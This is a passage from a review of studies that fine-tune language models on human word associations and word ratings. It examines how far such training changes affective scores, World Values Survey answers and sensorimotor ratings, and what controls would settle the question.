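| English | Llama | .754 | .875 | .295 | .437 |
| English | Qwen | .633 | .761 | .238 | .327 |
| Mandarin | Llama | .260 | .689 | .057 | .277 |
| Mandarin | Qwen | .481 | .689 | .159 | .279 |

Fine-tuning raised the number of matches in Llama's first five words from 3.8 to 4.4 in English and from 1.3 to 3.4 in Mandarin. Qwen began well ahead of Llama in Mandarin, but the two were level after fine-tuning. Part of Llama's gain in Mandarin may have come from learning to do the task in Chinese at all.

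Liu and colleagues describe precision at K as overlap with people's top K responses. Their scores look high for that measure, so the team may instead have counted a match with any human response, as Xiang and colleagues did in their study of moral associations.

PPO produced much smaller gains on its own task. The correlation between the model's ranking and people's rose from .241 to .270 for Llama in English and from .211 to .226 in Mandarin. Qwen gained about .03 in each language. Noise in the target rankings may explain why the correlations stayed low.

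A better prompt might have achieved much of what supervised fine-tuning did in English. Xiang and colleagues gave the same untuned Llama the instructions that human participants see, and for 279 cues from the moral dictionary, a little under 80% of its top ten responses matched people's. Liu and colleagues asked for a comprehensive list instead, and the figure for their test cues was 61% before fine-tuning and 77% after. However, the two sets of cues differ, and Xiang and colleagues used responses from all the English-speaking countries, which makes a match easier.

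Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, had already trained versions of the same two models on associations to fit them to particular cultures. They used responses from the United States, Britain, Oceania (Australia and New Zealand) and China. British participants, for example, tend to respond to the cue *red* with the idiom *see red*, while Australians are more likely to mention *red tape*. The researchers kept 881 cues shared by the English and Mandarin collections and held out 30% of them for testing.

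As well as using LoRA, they learnt a linear transformation for each culture:

h′ = h + ε h W(c)

Here h is the model's internal vector for the prompt, W(c) is a table of weights for culture c, and ε is .001. To steer the model towards Chinese associations, the researchers applied the Chinese table before the model predicted a word. They then ranked candidate words by the probability the model gave them. The score is the percentage of people's responses that appear in the top 20, with frequent responses counting for more.

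Fine-tuning raised the average score across the four cultures from 34 to 59 for Llama and from 30 to 60 for Qwen. Prompts that told the model which culture to consider reached at most 46 for Llama and 44 for Qwen.

Most of this improvement came from ordinary fine-tuning. On American responses, Llama's score rose from 43 to 76 without the transformation and to 80 with it. The transformation mattered more for Qwen on Chinese responses, where the score rose from 24 to 44 without it and to 59 with it. Dai and colleagues then tested the models on questions about values and everyday life, but not on valence or arousal.

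### How pleasant and exciting are the responses?

To compare affective responses, Liu and colleagues took each model's top ten responses to a test cue and looked up published ratings for those words. For English valence and arousal, they used the ratings from Warriner and colleagues. They took the median rating as the model's score for that cue. They scored people's responses in the same way, then compared the two sets of scores across all the test cues.

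The table gives the overall scores before and after supervised fine-tuning. Valence and arousal run from 1 to 9 and concreteness from 1 to 5. An asterisk means the model did not differ significantly from people.

| | People | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English valence | 5.514 | 5.398 | 5.543* | 5.337 | 5.484* |
| English arousal | 4.244 | 4.272* | 4.214 | 4.192 | 4.192 |
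| English concreteness | 3.644 | 3.378 | 3.582 | 3.368 | 3.535 |
| Mandarin valence | 5.386 | 5.341 | 5.427* | 5.352 | 5.411* |
| Mandarin arousal | 5.378 | 5.258 | 5.408* | 5.233 | 5.370* |
| Mandarin concreteness | 3.657 | 3.370 | 3.576 | 3.391 | 3.516 |

Going by the asterisks, fine-tuning brought valence to the human level in both languages and arousal to that level in Mandarin. In English, Llama matched people on arousal before fine-tuning but not after.

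The results are less dramatic when judged by the size of the differences. In Mandarin, Llama's valence score was .045 too low before fine-tuning and .041 too high after it, so it gained an asterisk while staying about as far from people as before. Llama's loss on English arousal is just as slight, from .028 too high to .030 too low. The improvements in English valence and Mandarin arousal are larger. Llama's gap shrank from .116 to .029 in English valence and from .120 to .030 in Mandarin arousal, and Qwen's shrank by more. But a gap of .116 was already small on a nine-point scale.

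Fine-tuning changed concreteness the most, closing about half to three-quarters of the gap with human responses, depending on the model and language. This addresses the abstractness that Xiang and colleagues had noted in untuned Llama's responses. PPO changed no score by more than .04.

Liu and colleagues also report the share of responses that were "emotional". In English, Llama's share fell from 78.2% to 75.5%, further below the human share of 84.6%, while Qwen's rose slightly, from 73.5% to 74.9%. In Mandarin, both models moved closer to the human share of 53.3%, with Llama rising from 31.8% to 41.9% and Qwen from 42.3% to 47.9%.

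They don't define the measure, but their analysis extends one by Xiang and colleagues, who counted every word in the emotion norms. If they did the same, the share mostly shows how many responses the norms cover.

Llama's fall in English would then mean that it gave more words that the norms don't list. Consistent with this, the share of Llama's English responses missing from the concreteness norms rose from 9.3% to 14.2%. For *Halloween*, the fine-tuned model's top ten included *leyton*, which has no rating in either set of norms. Training on full lists, which include entries such as *doug*, may have taught the model to produce odd responses along with common ones.

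### Can an overall score hide errors on individual words?

To decide whether a model differed from people, Liu and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It takes the difference between the model's score and people's for each cue, ranks the differences by size, and adds up the ranks of the positive and negative ones separately. If the two sums are similar, the test finds no significant difference. This invented example has four cues:

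| Cue | People's valence | Model's valence | Difference | Rank by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wedding | 7.5 | 3.0 | −4.5 | 3.5 |
| funeral | 2.5 | 7.0 | +4.5 | 3.5 |
| holiday | 7.0 | 3.5 | −3.5 | 1.5 |
| prison | 3.0 | 6.5 | +3.5 | 1.5 |

The positive and negative ranks each sum to 5, and the median valence is 5.0 for both people and the model. The test therefore finds no difference, even though the model responds negatively to weddings and positively to funerals.

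A real model is unlikely to be that wrong, but milder errors can cancel out in the same way. On a balanced set of cues, the two untuned models that Vintar and Javoršek found too emotional in both directions could have looked almost human overall.

Liu and colleagues' appendix gives the responses to two cues in full. The table shows the median valence of those responses for people and three versions of Llama.

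| Cue | People | Untuned | Supervised fine-tuning | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halloween | 7.00 | 4.59 | 6.37 | 5.96 |
| emotions | 2.83 | 6.90 | 6.56 | 2.60 |

For *Halloween*, untuned Llama listed *monster*, *skeleton* and *spider*, while people thought of *candy*, *holiday* and *party*. Supervised fine-tuning added *holiday* and *kid* to Llama's associations and removed most of the gap between the model and people.

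For *emotions*, the fine-tuned model's responses were still 3.7 points too pleasant. Its first four were *feelings*, *happy*, *sad* and *love*, the same four words that people gave most often. The difference came from the later responses, which included *anger*, *tears* and *cry* for people but *heart*, *thoughts* and *face* for the model. The PPO version shared only three of people's ten words but came much closer on valence, because it listed *guilt*, *shame* and *jealousy*. The number of words a model shares with people can therefore be a poor guide to how closely it matches the tone of their responses.

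The median for a cue like this is also sensitive to small changes in the responses. Seven of people's ten responses to *emotions* are unpleasant and three are pleasant. If two of the unpleasant ones had been pleasant, the median would have risen from 2.83 to about 4.5.

The prompt also put the untuned model at a disadvantage on this cue, because it included an instruction not to repeat similar concepts. People's list contains both *sad* and *sadness*, as well as *anger*, *angry* and *mad*. A model that followed the instruction would list fewer unpleasant words than people do, whatever it had learnt about feeling.

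Liu and colleagues don't report the correlation between the models' scores and people's across the test cues, or the average size of the gaps between them. Either would show whether the models became more accurate word by word. Their plots show that the spread of scores across cues became more like people's, but the spreads are also similar in the wedding and funeral example.

They also did not test dominance, the dimension on which associations had added most to text, even though Warriner and colleagues' ratings cover it for the same English words. They did not test agency-related or social-moral ratings either.

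All the scores describe the words a model lists when asked for associations, which is the task it was trained on. They don't show how a fine-tuned model would rate a word or write about it. Liu and colleagues also tested the models on survey questions about values, and the answers of most fine-tuned versions became closer to those of people in the target country.

### Does the training carry over to other tasks?

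In their 2026 poster abstract, De Deyne and colleagues instead fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on individual participants' responses, together with the instructions those participants had seen. Because *beer* appears many times after *brewery* in this data, the model can learn how common each response is, whereas a pooled list only ranks the responses. The researchers also adjusted the randomness of the model's output until its responses were as varied as people's.

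They tested the fine-tuned model on held-out cues and on new, unpublished associations, which Llama can't have seen in pre-training. People's most common response to a cue had a median rank of 1 among the fine-tuned model's responses and 3 among those of untuned models. The fine-tuned model's responses agreed with people's nearly as well as a second group of people's would. Fine-tuning also shifted the model's responses towards short, frequent and concrete words, which people tend to give too.

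De Deyne and colleagues then built a network from the model's associations and used it to predict how quickly people recognise written words and read words aloud. The fine-tuned model's network predicted these times almost as well as human associations do, and much better than the untuned model's network did. It was also among the best predictors of how similar or related people judge two words to be.

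These results go beyond the task the model was trained on, but earlier work makes them less surprising. Aeschbach and colleagues found in German that human associations predict recognition times and similarity judgements, so a good imitation of those associations should predict them too. The predictions also came from the words the model produced, so they don't show that its internal vectors became more human. In practice, a model could usefully supply associations for words that no participant has seen.

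Such benefits are not automatic. In 2025 Zemla and Castro, in *Fine-tuning Semantic Vectors With Semantic Fluency Data*, adjusted word2vec vectors to fit a related task, semantic fluency, in which people list as many members of a category as they can. Their 63 participants had 30 seconds for each of 27 categories, such as birds or sports. People tend to name similar things in a row, so the researchers gave each of the vectors' 300 numbers a weight and chose the weights that made the observed sequences most probable:

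similarity(i, j) = Σ w(d) × i(d) × j(d)

The sum runs over the 300 numbers, and w(d) is the weight on number d. With separate weights for each category, the best version identified the category of a new participant's list 40.5% of the time, against 3.6% by chance. Although both tasks depend on similarity, the weights generally didn't help predict people's ratings of how similar two things are, and for vegetables they made the predictions much worse. A language model has far more capacity than 300 weights, so this result is only a warning that fine-tuning on one task may not help with another.

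The abstract by De Deyne and colleagues contains no affective results, and no full paper seems to have appeared yet. The obvious next test is to use the neighbour method to estimate valence, arousal and dominance from the fine-tuned model's associations. Zhang and Ma did this for an untuned Llama 3.1 8B, whose associations predicted all three less well than people's did. If fine-tuning closed most of that gap on held-out words, that would be good evidence that the model's associations had become more human in their affective content, at least for individual words. The test would be more convincing if it included a second model fine-tuned on equally long lists of words that occur together in text, because training on any word lists of this kind might teach a model to give short, common words.

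## Does fine-tuning on word associations change a model's answers about values?

Liu and colleagues also gave their fine-tuned models a survey about values. The models trained on Chinese associations answered more like Chinese respondents than before, and most of those trained on American associations answered more like Americans. It is much less certain that the models learnt values from the associations, because the researchers didn't check whether other training would have had the same effect.

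Fine-tuning on word associations could plausibly change a model's answers about values. Ramezani and Xu had already found that a country's moral associations correlate with its answers to the World Values Survey (WVS). Liu and colleagues reason that if links between words reflect deeper values, a model that learns the links may also learn the values. For example, Americans respond to *red* with words such as *danger* and *anger*, while Chinese participants respond with words such as *happiness* and *luck*.

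### Comparing a model with a country

The researchers used the survey's seventh wave, which covered 2,596 people in the United States and 3,036 in China. They dropped the demographic questions and kept the 221 others asked in both countries. Each model saw the survey's introduction, a question and numbered options, and could reply only with an option's number. The text was in English for comparison with American respondents and in Chinese for comparison with Chinese respondents. The researchers rescaled the probabilities of the option numbers to add up to 1, then compared them with the share of people who chose each option.

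When asked whether freedom or equality is more important, 77% of Americans and 34% of Chinese respondents chose freedom. Untuned Qwen gave freedom a probability of 83%, which fell to 33% after supervised fine-tuning on Chinese word associations.

Liu and colleagues measured the gap between people's answers P and the model's answers Q in two ways. Jensen-Shannon distance (JSD) compares each with their average, M = (P + Q) / 2:

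JSD = √( ½ Σ P(i) log[P(i) / M(i)] + ½ Σ Q(i) log[Q(i) / M(i)] )

It ignores the order of the options, so a model that says *always* when people say *never* scores no worse than one that says *rarely*. Earth mover's distance (EMD) does take account of order. It treats the probabilities as piles of earth and measures how much has to move, and how far, to turn one set of piles into the other:

EMD = (1/n) Σ |δ(k)|, where δ(k) = [P(1) + … + P(k)] − [Q(1) + … + Q(k)]

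Here n is the number of options. For freedom or equality, n is 2 and δ(2) is always 0, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. The distance between Qwen and Chinese respondents is therefore:

- before tuning: |.34 − .83| / 2 = .245
- after tuning: |.34 − .33| / 2 = .005

JSD, with natural logarithms, falls from .36 to .01. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) describes a more common version of EMD, which divides by n − 1 and would give .49 and .01. Some of Liu and colleagues' single-question figures fit that version better than their own formula, but the choice of version doesn't affect whether a model moved closer on a given question.

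### How far did the answers move?

The table gives each model's average distance from people's answers over all 221 questions. Each tuned model was trained on word associations from the country whose answers it was compared with. An asterisk marks a significant improvement over the untuned small model.

| Model | American answers, JSD | American answers, EMD | Chinese answers, JSD | Chinese answers, EMD |
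|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, untuned | .324 | .102 | .459 | .152 |
| Llama 8B, supervised | .392 | .114 | .421* | .129* |
| Llama 8B, PPO | .288* | .092 | .334* | .112* |
| Qwen 7B, untuned | .388 | .131 | .415 | .139 |
| Qwen 7B, supervised | .355* | .118 | .325* | .100* |
| Qwen 7B, PPO | .353* | .125 | .374* | .123* |
| Llama 70B, untuned | .294* | .094 | .333* | .100* |
| Qwen 72B, untuned | .262* | .109* | .328* | .116* |

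All four Chinese-trained models moved closer to Chinese answers on both measures. The American results were weaker. PPO, the reinforcement learning method, brought Llama closer to American answers, but supervised fine-tuning pushed it further away. None of the American-trained models improved significantly on EMD.

The best small models roughly matched models about ten times their size. On Chinese answers, Qwen with supervised fine-tuning was level with both large models. On American answers, Llama with PPO was level with Llama 70B, and it beat Qwen 72B on EMD but not on JSD. Size doesn't necessarily help on such a test, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) found that on exam questions most models, especially very large ones, put almost all the probability on one option. A model that did this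 on a survey would match a divided population poorly, even if it picked the majority's answer.

Liu and colleagues also took the 50 questions on which the two countries differ most and counted how many of a model's answers were closer to each country's answers. The table compares these counts with the overall distances for the models with supervised fine-tuning.

| Associations | Model | Answers leaning towards that country, out of 50 | JSD from that country, all 221 questions |
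|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Qwen | 13 → 25 | .415 → .325 |
| Chinese | Llama | 20 → 24 | .459 → .421 |
| American | Qwen | 30 → 26 | .388 → .355 |
| American | Llama | 31 → 36 | .324 → .392 |

Qwen's Chinese-leaning answers nearly doubled, but half of its answers still leaned American. With American training, the two measures gave conflicting results for both models. Qwen moved closer to American answers overall, but fewer of its answers on the divisive questions leaned American. Llama moved further from American answers overall, while more of its answers on those questions leaned American. The overall distance therefore seems to depend partly on something other than which country a model resembles.

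### Flatter answers

One possible explanation is how evenly a model spreads its probability across the answers. Large populations rarely agree completely, so a model that puts too much probability on one answer can get closer to them just by spreading it more evenly. On freedom or equality, a model that gave each option 50% would have an EMD of .08 from Chinese respondents, far better than untuned Qwen's .245, without any information about China. It would also count as Chinese-leaning, because Chinese respondents were more evenly divided than Americans.

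Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested 43 models in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*. They concluded that a model usually appears most aligned with whichever group's answers are closest to an even split. The pattern also held on World Values Survey (WVS) questions.

Changing the temperature flattens a model's answers without any training. It replaces each probability q(i) with

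q(i)^(1/T) / Σ q(j)^(1/T)

A temperature T above 1 makes the probabilities more even without changing their order. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tested temperature scaling on a small Llama model and about 1,500 American opinion questions. Using a single temperature for all the questions cut the average earth mover's distance from .22 to .17.

Something similar may have happened to Llama. Liu and colleagues report its answers to five questions before and after supervised fine-tuning on Chinese associations. The table shows the percentage for the first option of each question. The last column shows the untuned model's answers after applying a temperature of 1.6, a value that suits these five questions.

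| First option | Chinese respondents | Llama, untuned | Llama, tuned | Llama, untuned, T = 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom matters more than equality | 34 | 93 | 83 | 83 |
| Believes in heaven | 12 | 97 | 85 | 90 |
| Believes in God | 17 | 94 | 87 | 85 |
| Believes in life after death | 12 | 95 | 87 | 86 |
| Neighbours never have to pay bribes | 4 | 93 | 77 | 78 |

Changing the temperature reproduces the tuned answers to within five percentage points. Llama still gave the same top answer to each of the five questions, and moved closer to Chinese respondents only because its probabilities were spread more evenly across the possible answers. Five questions are too few to draw conclusions about all 221, but on these there is no sign that Llama learnt anything about China.

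Flattening can't explain Qwen's answers to the same questions, because its top answers changed. Its probability for heaven fell from 71% to 18%, and for life after death from 90% to 36%. On bribery, its top answer went from *rarely* to *frequently*.

Fine-tuning could also have produced these shifts merely by weakening a preference for the number 1, the label of the first option. Qwen moved away from the first option on all five questions, and on a sixth about hell. Language models often favour an option for its label or position, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found such biases in every model they tested. Liu and colleagues kept the options in a fixed order, so their results can't rule out this explanation. Asking each question with the options in every possible order and averaging the answers would remove these biases.

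### Would other training have done the same?

Liu and colleagues compare their tuned models only with untuned ones, not with models trained on shuffled associations or on other text in the same language. They also didn't give the Chinese-trained models the American survey in English, or the reverse. They explain that they want a separate model for each culture, to be used only in that culture, so they don't evaluate its effect on other cultures. That is reasonable for a product, but it doesn't show whether tuning made the models' answers more Chinese or American, or just made the models better at imitating survey respondents in general.

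The cross-country test matters because a model that fits one group better after fine-tuning can fit another worse. Czolgowski and Iyasele saw this when they fine-tuned a Polish model directly on survey answers. The model fitted American groups worst before fine-tuning and elderly Chinese people worst afterwards.

The closest precedent suggests the content of the training data may matter less than one would expect. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (2024), Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova fine-tuned mT5, a small multilingual model, on translations of the same Wikipedia, Bible or Quran passages into Farsi, Korean, Hindi and Russian, and also on English news articles. They then had it fill in blanks in 237 statements based on World Values Survey (WVS) questions, in 13 languages.

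Training on Wikipedia and news changed 7–35% of the model's answers, depending on the languages involved, and training on religious texts changed 9–43%. On average, only 14% of the changes were unique to one training language. In Tagalog, training on the Bible or the Quran brought the model's answers closer to those of Germany, Pakistan, Serbia and Vietnam, which looks more like a general improvement than the transfer of any one culture's values. Choenni and colleagues suggest that the meaning of the training text may not be the main cause of the shifts. Their model is far smaller and older than Llama 3.1 8B and still matched people poorly after training, so the result is a reason to include a control but isn't evidence that Liu and colleagues are wrong.

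*Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that models' political answers change with the language of the prompt. It finds no detectable link between these changes and the values that WVS records for the language's speakers, though a test with only 16 languages could have missed one. Training in Chinese might likewise shift a model's answers in ways that have little to do with Chinese values.

The untuned models may also have been at a disadvantage in Chinese. The English introduction describes the model as part of a representative sample of people in the United States, whereas the Chinese one describes a study of local governance and urbanisation and doesn't mention China.

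Naming the country in a prompt can make a large difference. In *The Culture Within*, Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B for advice on everyday situations, such as what a host should do with a wrapped present. Its advice followed the local custom 44% of the time when the prompt named no country and 58% when it did. When no country was named, the models they tested behaved much as if the setting were the United States. A sentence naming China might therefore have achieved part of what fine-tuning did, although following customs is different from answering survey questions.

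### Why do the two training methods disagree?

For Llama, the training method that taught the model less about word associations changed its survey answers more. Supervised fine-tuning made its Chinese associations much more like people's, but reduced its JSD from Chinese answers by only .038. PPO barely improved its ranking of associations, but reduced the JSD by .125, the largest change in the study. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the content of the associations changed the answers. The results for Qwen were mixed. Supervised fine-tuning worked better than PPO on Chinese answers, as the content explanation predicts, but the two methods were about equal on American ones.

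Liu and colleagues don't explain the disagreement, but the training format could be responsible. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reply with a list of words, whereas PPO trains it to follow formatting instructions and write numbered ranks, which is closer to picking a numbered option in a survey. After supervised fine-tuning, a model might give all the option numbers a very low probability because it was trained to reply with words. Rescaling those probabilities would hide this and could magnify small, arbitrary differences between the options. Liu and colleagues don't report the total probability of the option numbers before rescaling, which would show whether this happened.

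Chance may also have affected the results. The researchers trained only one model for each combination of country, model family and method, eight in all, so the study doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs.

Another problem with PPO is that a model can improve without learning from the reward. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) confirms an earlier finding that random rewards raise the maths scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a relative of the Qwen model used here. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that random rewards added 21.4 points in the original experiment, while correct rewards added 29.1. Researchers still disagree about why. Llama 3.1 8B gained little or got worse, so the concern is greater for Qwen. Running PPO with random rewards would show how much of the change in survey answers comes from learning to rank associations.

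### Beliefs, perceptions and moral judgements

"Values" covers several things in this survey. Whether God or heaven exists is a question of belief, and how often people nearby pay bribes is a question about local conditions. Someone who thinks bribery is common may still think it is wrong. Choosing between freedom and equality is closer to a moral judgement, but both are good things. Liu and colleagues print no example question about whether an action is right or wrong.

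The researchers class 23 of the survey's 221 questions as ethical values, and report that Qwen moved closer to Chinese answers on these after supervised fine-tuning. They show this result only in a chart, without a significance test for the topic. Qwen also improved on religious belief, political engagement, trust and safety, but got slightly worse on economic values and perceptions of corruption. The bribery question, on which it improved a great deal, is therefore not typical of its topic.

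It is also hard to trace the changed answers to particular associations. Liu and colleagues note that Chinese participants respond to *death* with words such as *reincarnation* and *new life*. If anything, those responses should make a model more likely to answer that it believes in life after death, but Qwen became much less likely to do so. That brought it closer to Chinese respondents, only 12% of whom said yes, but the cited associations don't explain the change.

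### An experiment that would settle it

The most useful control would keep the language and change the culture. Researchers could translate the American associations into Chinese, train a second model on them, and compare it with one trained on the real Chinese associations. Two more models would help to show what else matters:

| Training data, all in Chinese | What the model can learn |
|---|---|
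| Chinese associations | Chinese people's links between words |
| Translated American associations | American people's links between words |
| Chinese responses, shuffled among the cues | Common responses and the list format, but no real links |
| Words that occur together in Chinese text | Links between words in writing |

Each model would answer the questions in both languages, and the researchers would compare its answers with those of both countries. A simple score for how Chinese a model's answers are is

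lean = distance from American answers − distance from Chinese answers

In an invented example, the untuned model is .41 from American answers and .42 from Chinese ones, so its lean toward the Chinese answers is −.01. After training on Chinese associations, the distances are .40 and .33, and the lean is .07. A model trained on translated American associations has distances of .39 and .34, and a lean of .05. Only .02 of the .08 gain over the untuned model therefore comes from using Chinese rather than American associations. Without the model trained on American associations, the whole gain could be wrongly attributed to that difference.

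To control for option order, the researchers would average results over different orders of the options. To control for flattening, they would choose the best temperature for every model, including the untuned one, on a separate set of questions, and report how well an even split across the options would score. The untuned model should also get a prompt that names China. Repeating each training run several times would show whether a difference of .02 is more than chance.

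Translation would cause some trouble, because associations often depend on idioms. For example, Chinese participants link *green* with *hat* because of a saying about unfaithfulness, but the pair makes no sense in English. Running the experiment in English as well, with translated Chinese associations, would show whether awkward translations had distorted the result. The first step would be much easier because it needs no new training. Liu and colleagues already have models trained on each country's associations, and could give each model the other country's survey.

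## Does fine-tuning on human word ratings generalise?

Human ratings measure how a word feels directly, as a number, while word associations give only indirect evidence, so anyone who wants a model to rate words as people do can train it on the ratings themselves. This training improves ratings of words that weren't in the training data, and much of the gain can carry over to another language. Hardly anyone has tested whether it changes anything besides ratings. Good models already rate valence well, so fine-tuning has little to add there.

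### Training a model to give a number

Conde and colleagues describe the fine-tuning procedure in their guide to producing word norms with language models. Researchers ask the model to rate a word, supply the average human rating as the correct answer, and adjust the weights to bring the model's output closer to that rating. They repeat this for every word in a training set, then test the model on other words.

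Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, used prompts of this kind. One asks the model to answer as a native speaker of English and rate from 0 to 5 how strongly the concept *apple* "is experienced by seeing", replying only with a number. Suppose the human rating is 4, and the model gives 3 a probability of .60 and 4 a probability of .20. Supervised fine-tuning normally minimises

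loss = −log p(correct answer)

With natural logarithms, the loss is −log(.20) = 1.61. If training raises the probability of 4 to .60, the loss falls to .51. This formula treats 0 and 3 as equally wrong, although 3 is much closer to 4. The model has to learn the order of the numbers from pre-training or from many examples.

Average human ratings are seldom whole numbers, which complicates fine-tuning. Conde and colleagues found that models trained on decimal ratings seemed to use fewer distinct answers than untuned models whose ratings were calculated as probability-weighted averages. They recommend more research on this before choosing a rating format.

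### How many ratings, and of which words?

The best-documented gains are for age of acquisition. Sendín, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Combining the power of large language models with finetuning*, had GPT-4o-mini estimate the age at which people learn Spanish words. Its estimates correlated with human ratings at .75, compared with .85 between human raters. Fine-tuning on 2,000 human ratings brought the model to about the human level. But Conde and colleagues describe a study in English in which fine-tuning on 2,000 ratings hardly improved the model's estimates. They suggest that the pre-training data contained far more English than Spanish, or already included the English ratings.

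More ratings than that added little for age of acquisition, while reaction times, which are noisier, needed about 5,000 words. The guide recommends collecting ratings for at least 3,000 words, with 1,800 for training and 1,200 for testing. Fewer can be enough when the untuned model is very bad at the task. *To Words and Beyond* trained models on 527 words to predict how well people remember a word. The tuned models explained 53–59% of the variance on new words. A formula based on word frequency and the number of meanings and synonyms explained 28%.

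The choice of fine-tuning words matters as well as the number. A random sample of English dictionary words would include many that most participants don't know, and these would all get the same low familiarity rating. Choosing only words that the model gets wrong is risky too, because it can distort the model's ratings of ordinary words. Conde and colleagues recommend combining randomly sampled words with words the model gets wrong.

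The training data can also impose unintended limits. The Spanish age-of-acquisition ratings used a single category for every word learnt after age 11, so the fine-tuned model gave an age of 10 or 11 for all late-learnt words. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on valence ratings for a list without very unpleasant words could fail to give such words low enough ratings.

The guide's case study measures how much of the improvement from fine-tuning is specific to the set of ratings used for training. Conde and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the familiarity of 1,500 English words and tested it on 1,045 others. Each word had two human ratings, one from the Glasgow norms and one from the older MRC database. They trained separate models on the Glasgow ratings, the MRC ratings and the average of the two. The table shows the gain in Spearman's correlation over the untuned model.

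| Trained on | Gain on Glasgow ratings | Gain on MRC ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow ratings | .10 | .04 |
| MRC ratings | .03 | .09 |
| Average of the two | .09 | .08 |

Well over half of each gain from fine-tuning disappeared when the test used another group's ratings of the same property. The model had apparently learnt something about familiarity, but more about how the participants in one study used the scale. Averaging the two sets of ratings removed most of this problem. Studies that train and test on different words from the same set of ratings can't detect the problem.

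### Valence, arousal and dominance

The guide reports no fine-tuning on valence or arousal. It advises against fine-tuning when a model already agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other, which is roughly true of GPT-4o's valence ratings. *Updating the German Psycholinguistic Word Toolbox with AI-Generated Estimates* (Conde, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini's estimates of valence and arousal for German words correlated strongly with people's ratings. It reports fine-tuning only for age of acquisition and familiarity.

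An earlier study did train on the affective ratings, with an older kind of model. In *Extrapolation of affective norms using transformer-based neural networks*, Plisiecki and Sobieszek (2023) started with ERNIE 2.0, which turns text into vectors and doesn't hold conversations. For each property, they added a small network that converts the vector into a number between 0 and 1. Such networks usually learn from the squared error, which penalises large errors more than small ones. They trained the model on about 11,600 of the English words that Warriner and colleagues had collected ratings for, and tested it on 983 others that are also in ANEW.

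| Rating | Fine-tuned ERNIE | Neighbour method with associations |
|---|---|---|
| Valence | .95 | .86 |
| Arousal | .76 | .69 |
| Dominance | .86 | .75 |

The last column repeats the English results of Vankrunkelsven and colleagues, who used different test words. A later association-based method from the same group reached .89, .76 and .77, so the fine-tuned model does no better on arousal. The gain on dominance is more interesting, because Conde and colleagues had found in *Psycholinguistic Word Features* that untuned chat models match people less well on dominance than on valence.

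In the study by Ogg and colleagues, untuned GPT-4o had reached .90 for valence and .79 for arousal on ANEW words. Fine-tuning on thousands of ratings therefore gave the older model an advantage over GPT-4o on valence but not on arousal. Fine-tuning GPT-4o itself might do better, but that is a guess.

The ratings from Plisiecki and Sobieszek's model also fit one norm much better than others, as the familiarity ratings did. Martínez and colleagues, who call it a version of GPT-3, used it as the fine-tuned model in their comparison. Its valence ratings correlated at .97 with Warriner's, but that figure includes the words it was trained on. The correlations were .91 with the Glasgow norms and .86 with Mohammad's lexicon, slightly below the .93 and .87 for GPT-4o without fine-tuning. Training on one norm therefore gave it no advantage over GPT-4o in predicting other people's ratings.

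Plisiecki and Sobieszek tested two harder kinds of generalisation. First, they trained a model only on concrete words and tested it on 364 abstract ones. The correlations between its predictions and human ratings were .94 for valence and .86 for dominance, as high as on a random set of words, but the correlation for arousal fell from .76 to .67. The valence and dominance results are encouraging because text vectors lacked affective information about abstract words in the triad experiment.

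The second test addressed the norms' bias towards short, common words, which makes a held-out sample from a norm easier to predict than the rest of the language. Plisiecki and Sobieszek drew 150 random Polish words that were missing from the Polish norms and had people rate 30 of them on each of five properties. The model's correlation with people's ratings, averaged over the five properties, was 11% lower than on the original test words. For valence it fell from .93 to .70, but with only 30 words the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from .45 to .89.

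### Ratings of the senses and the body

Wu and colleagues chose properties on which untuned models do badly. The Lancaster norms cover six senses, including sensation inside the body, and action with five parts of the body, such as the hand or foot. The five action scales matter here because bodily action is one of the agency-related dimensions on which word associations had added information beyond that in text in psychNorms.

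The researchers found 3,930 pairs of English and Dutch words that translate into each other, and used 2,358 pairs for training and the other 1,572 for testing. A word in the test set therefore couldn't appear in training as its own translation. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini in three ways:

- on English ratings for all 11 scales, which made 25,938 examples
- on Dutch ratings for the six senses, which made 14,148 examples
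- on 800 multiple-choice questions in English about what things look, sound, feel, taste or smell like

Each model rated every test word on every scale, and these ratings formed the word's vector. The model's vectors were then compared with people's using representational similarity analysis. The table shows the correlations for the two models trained on ratings.

| Model | English words, 11 scales | Dutch words, 6 scales |
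|---|---|---|
| Untuned | .192 | .125 |
| Trained on English ratings | .724 | .641 |
| Trained on Dutch ratings | .577 | .721 |

Fine-tuning on English ratings produced 87% of the gain on Dutch words that fine-tuning on Dutch ratings did. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings produced 72% of the gain on English words that fine-tuning on English ratings did, but the English test included motor ratings, which the Dutch training data lacked.

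This transfer may depend on the property being rated. When Conde and colleagues used a model fine-tuned on English familiarity ratings to rate Spanish, German and Dutch words, its performance gradually deteriorated. A word's familiarity depends on how often people use it in that language, whereas a lemon tastes much the same to Dutch and English speakers. Ratings of feelings about words could transfer better than familiarity but less well than taste, since people in different countries probably agree more about *pain* than about *monarchy*.

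Ratings on the individual scales also improved a great deal. The untuned model's ratings for vision had a correlation of −.08 with people's, so they were almost useless for telling which words are more visual. After training on English ratings, seven of the 11 scales had correlations above .80. Taste improved least, from .36 to .56. Wu and colleagues point out that most words score below 1 out of 5 for taste and smell, so the training data contained few words with high taste ratings.

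Some of the untuned model's poor performance may be due to how it was tested. The prompt included no example words, and the model gave only its most probable answer. In the familiarity study, weighting the possible answers by their probabilities improved GPT-4o-mini's correlation by up to .10 without training. An improvement of that size could hardly explain the whole gain from fine-tuning, but a stronger baseline would have made it easier to judge how much the training added.

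### From the senses to action

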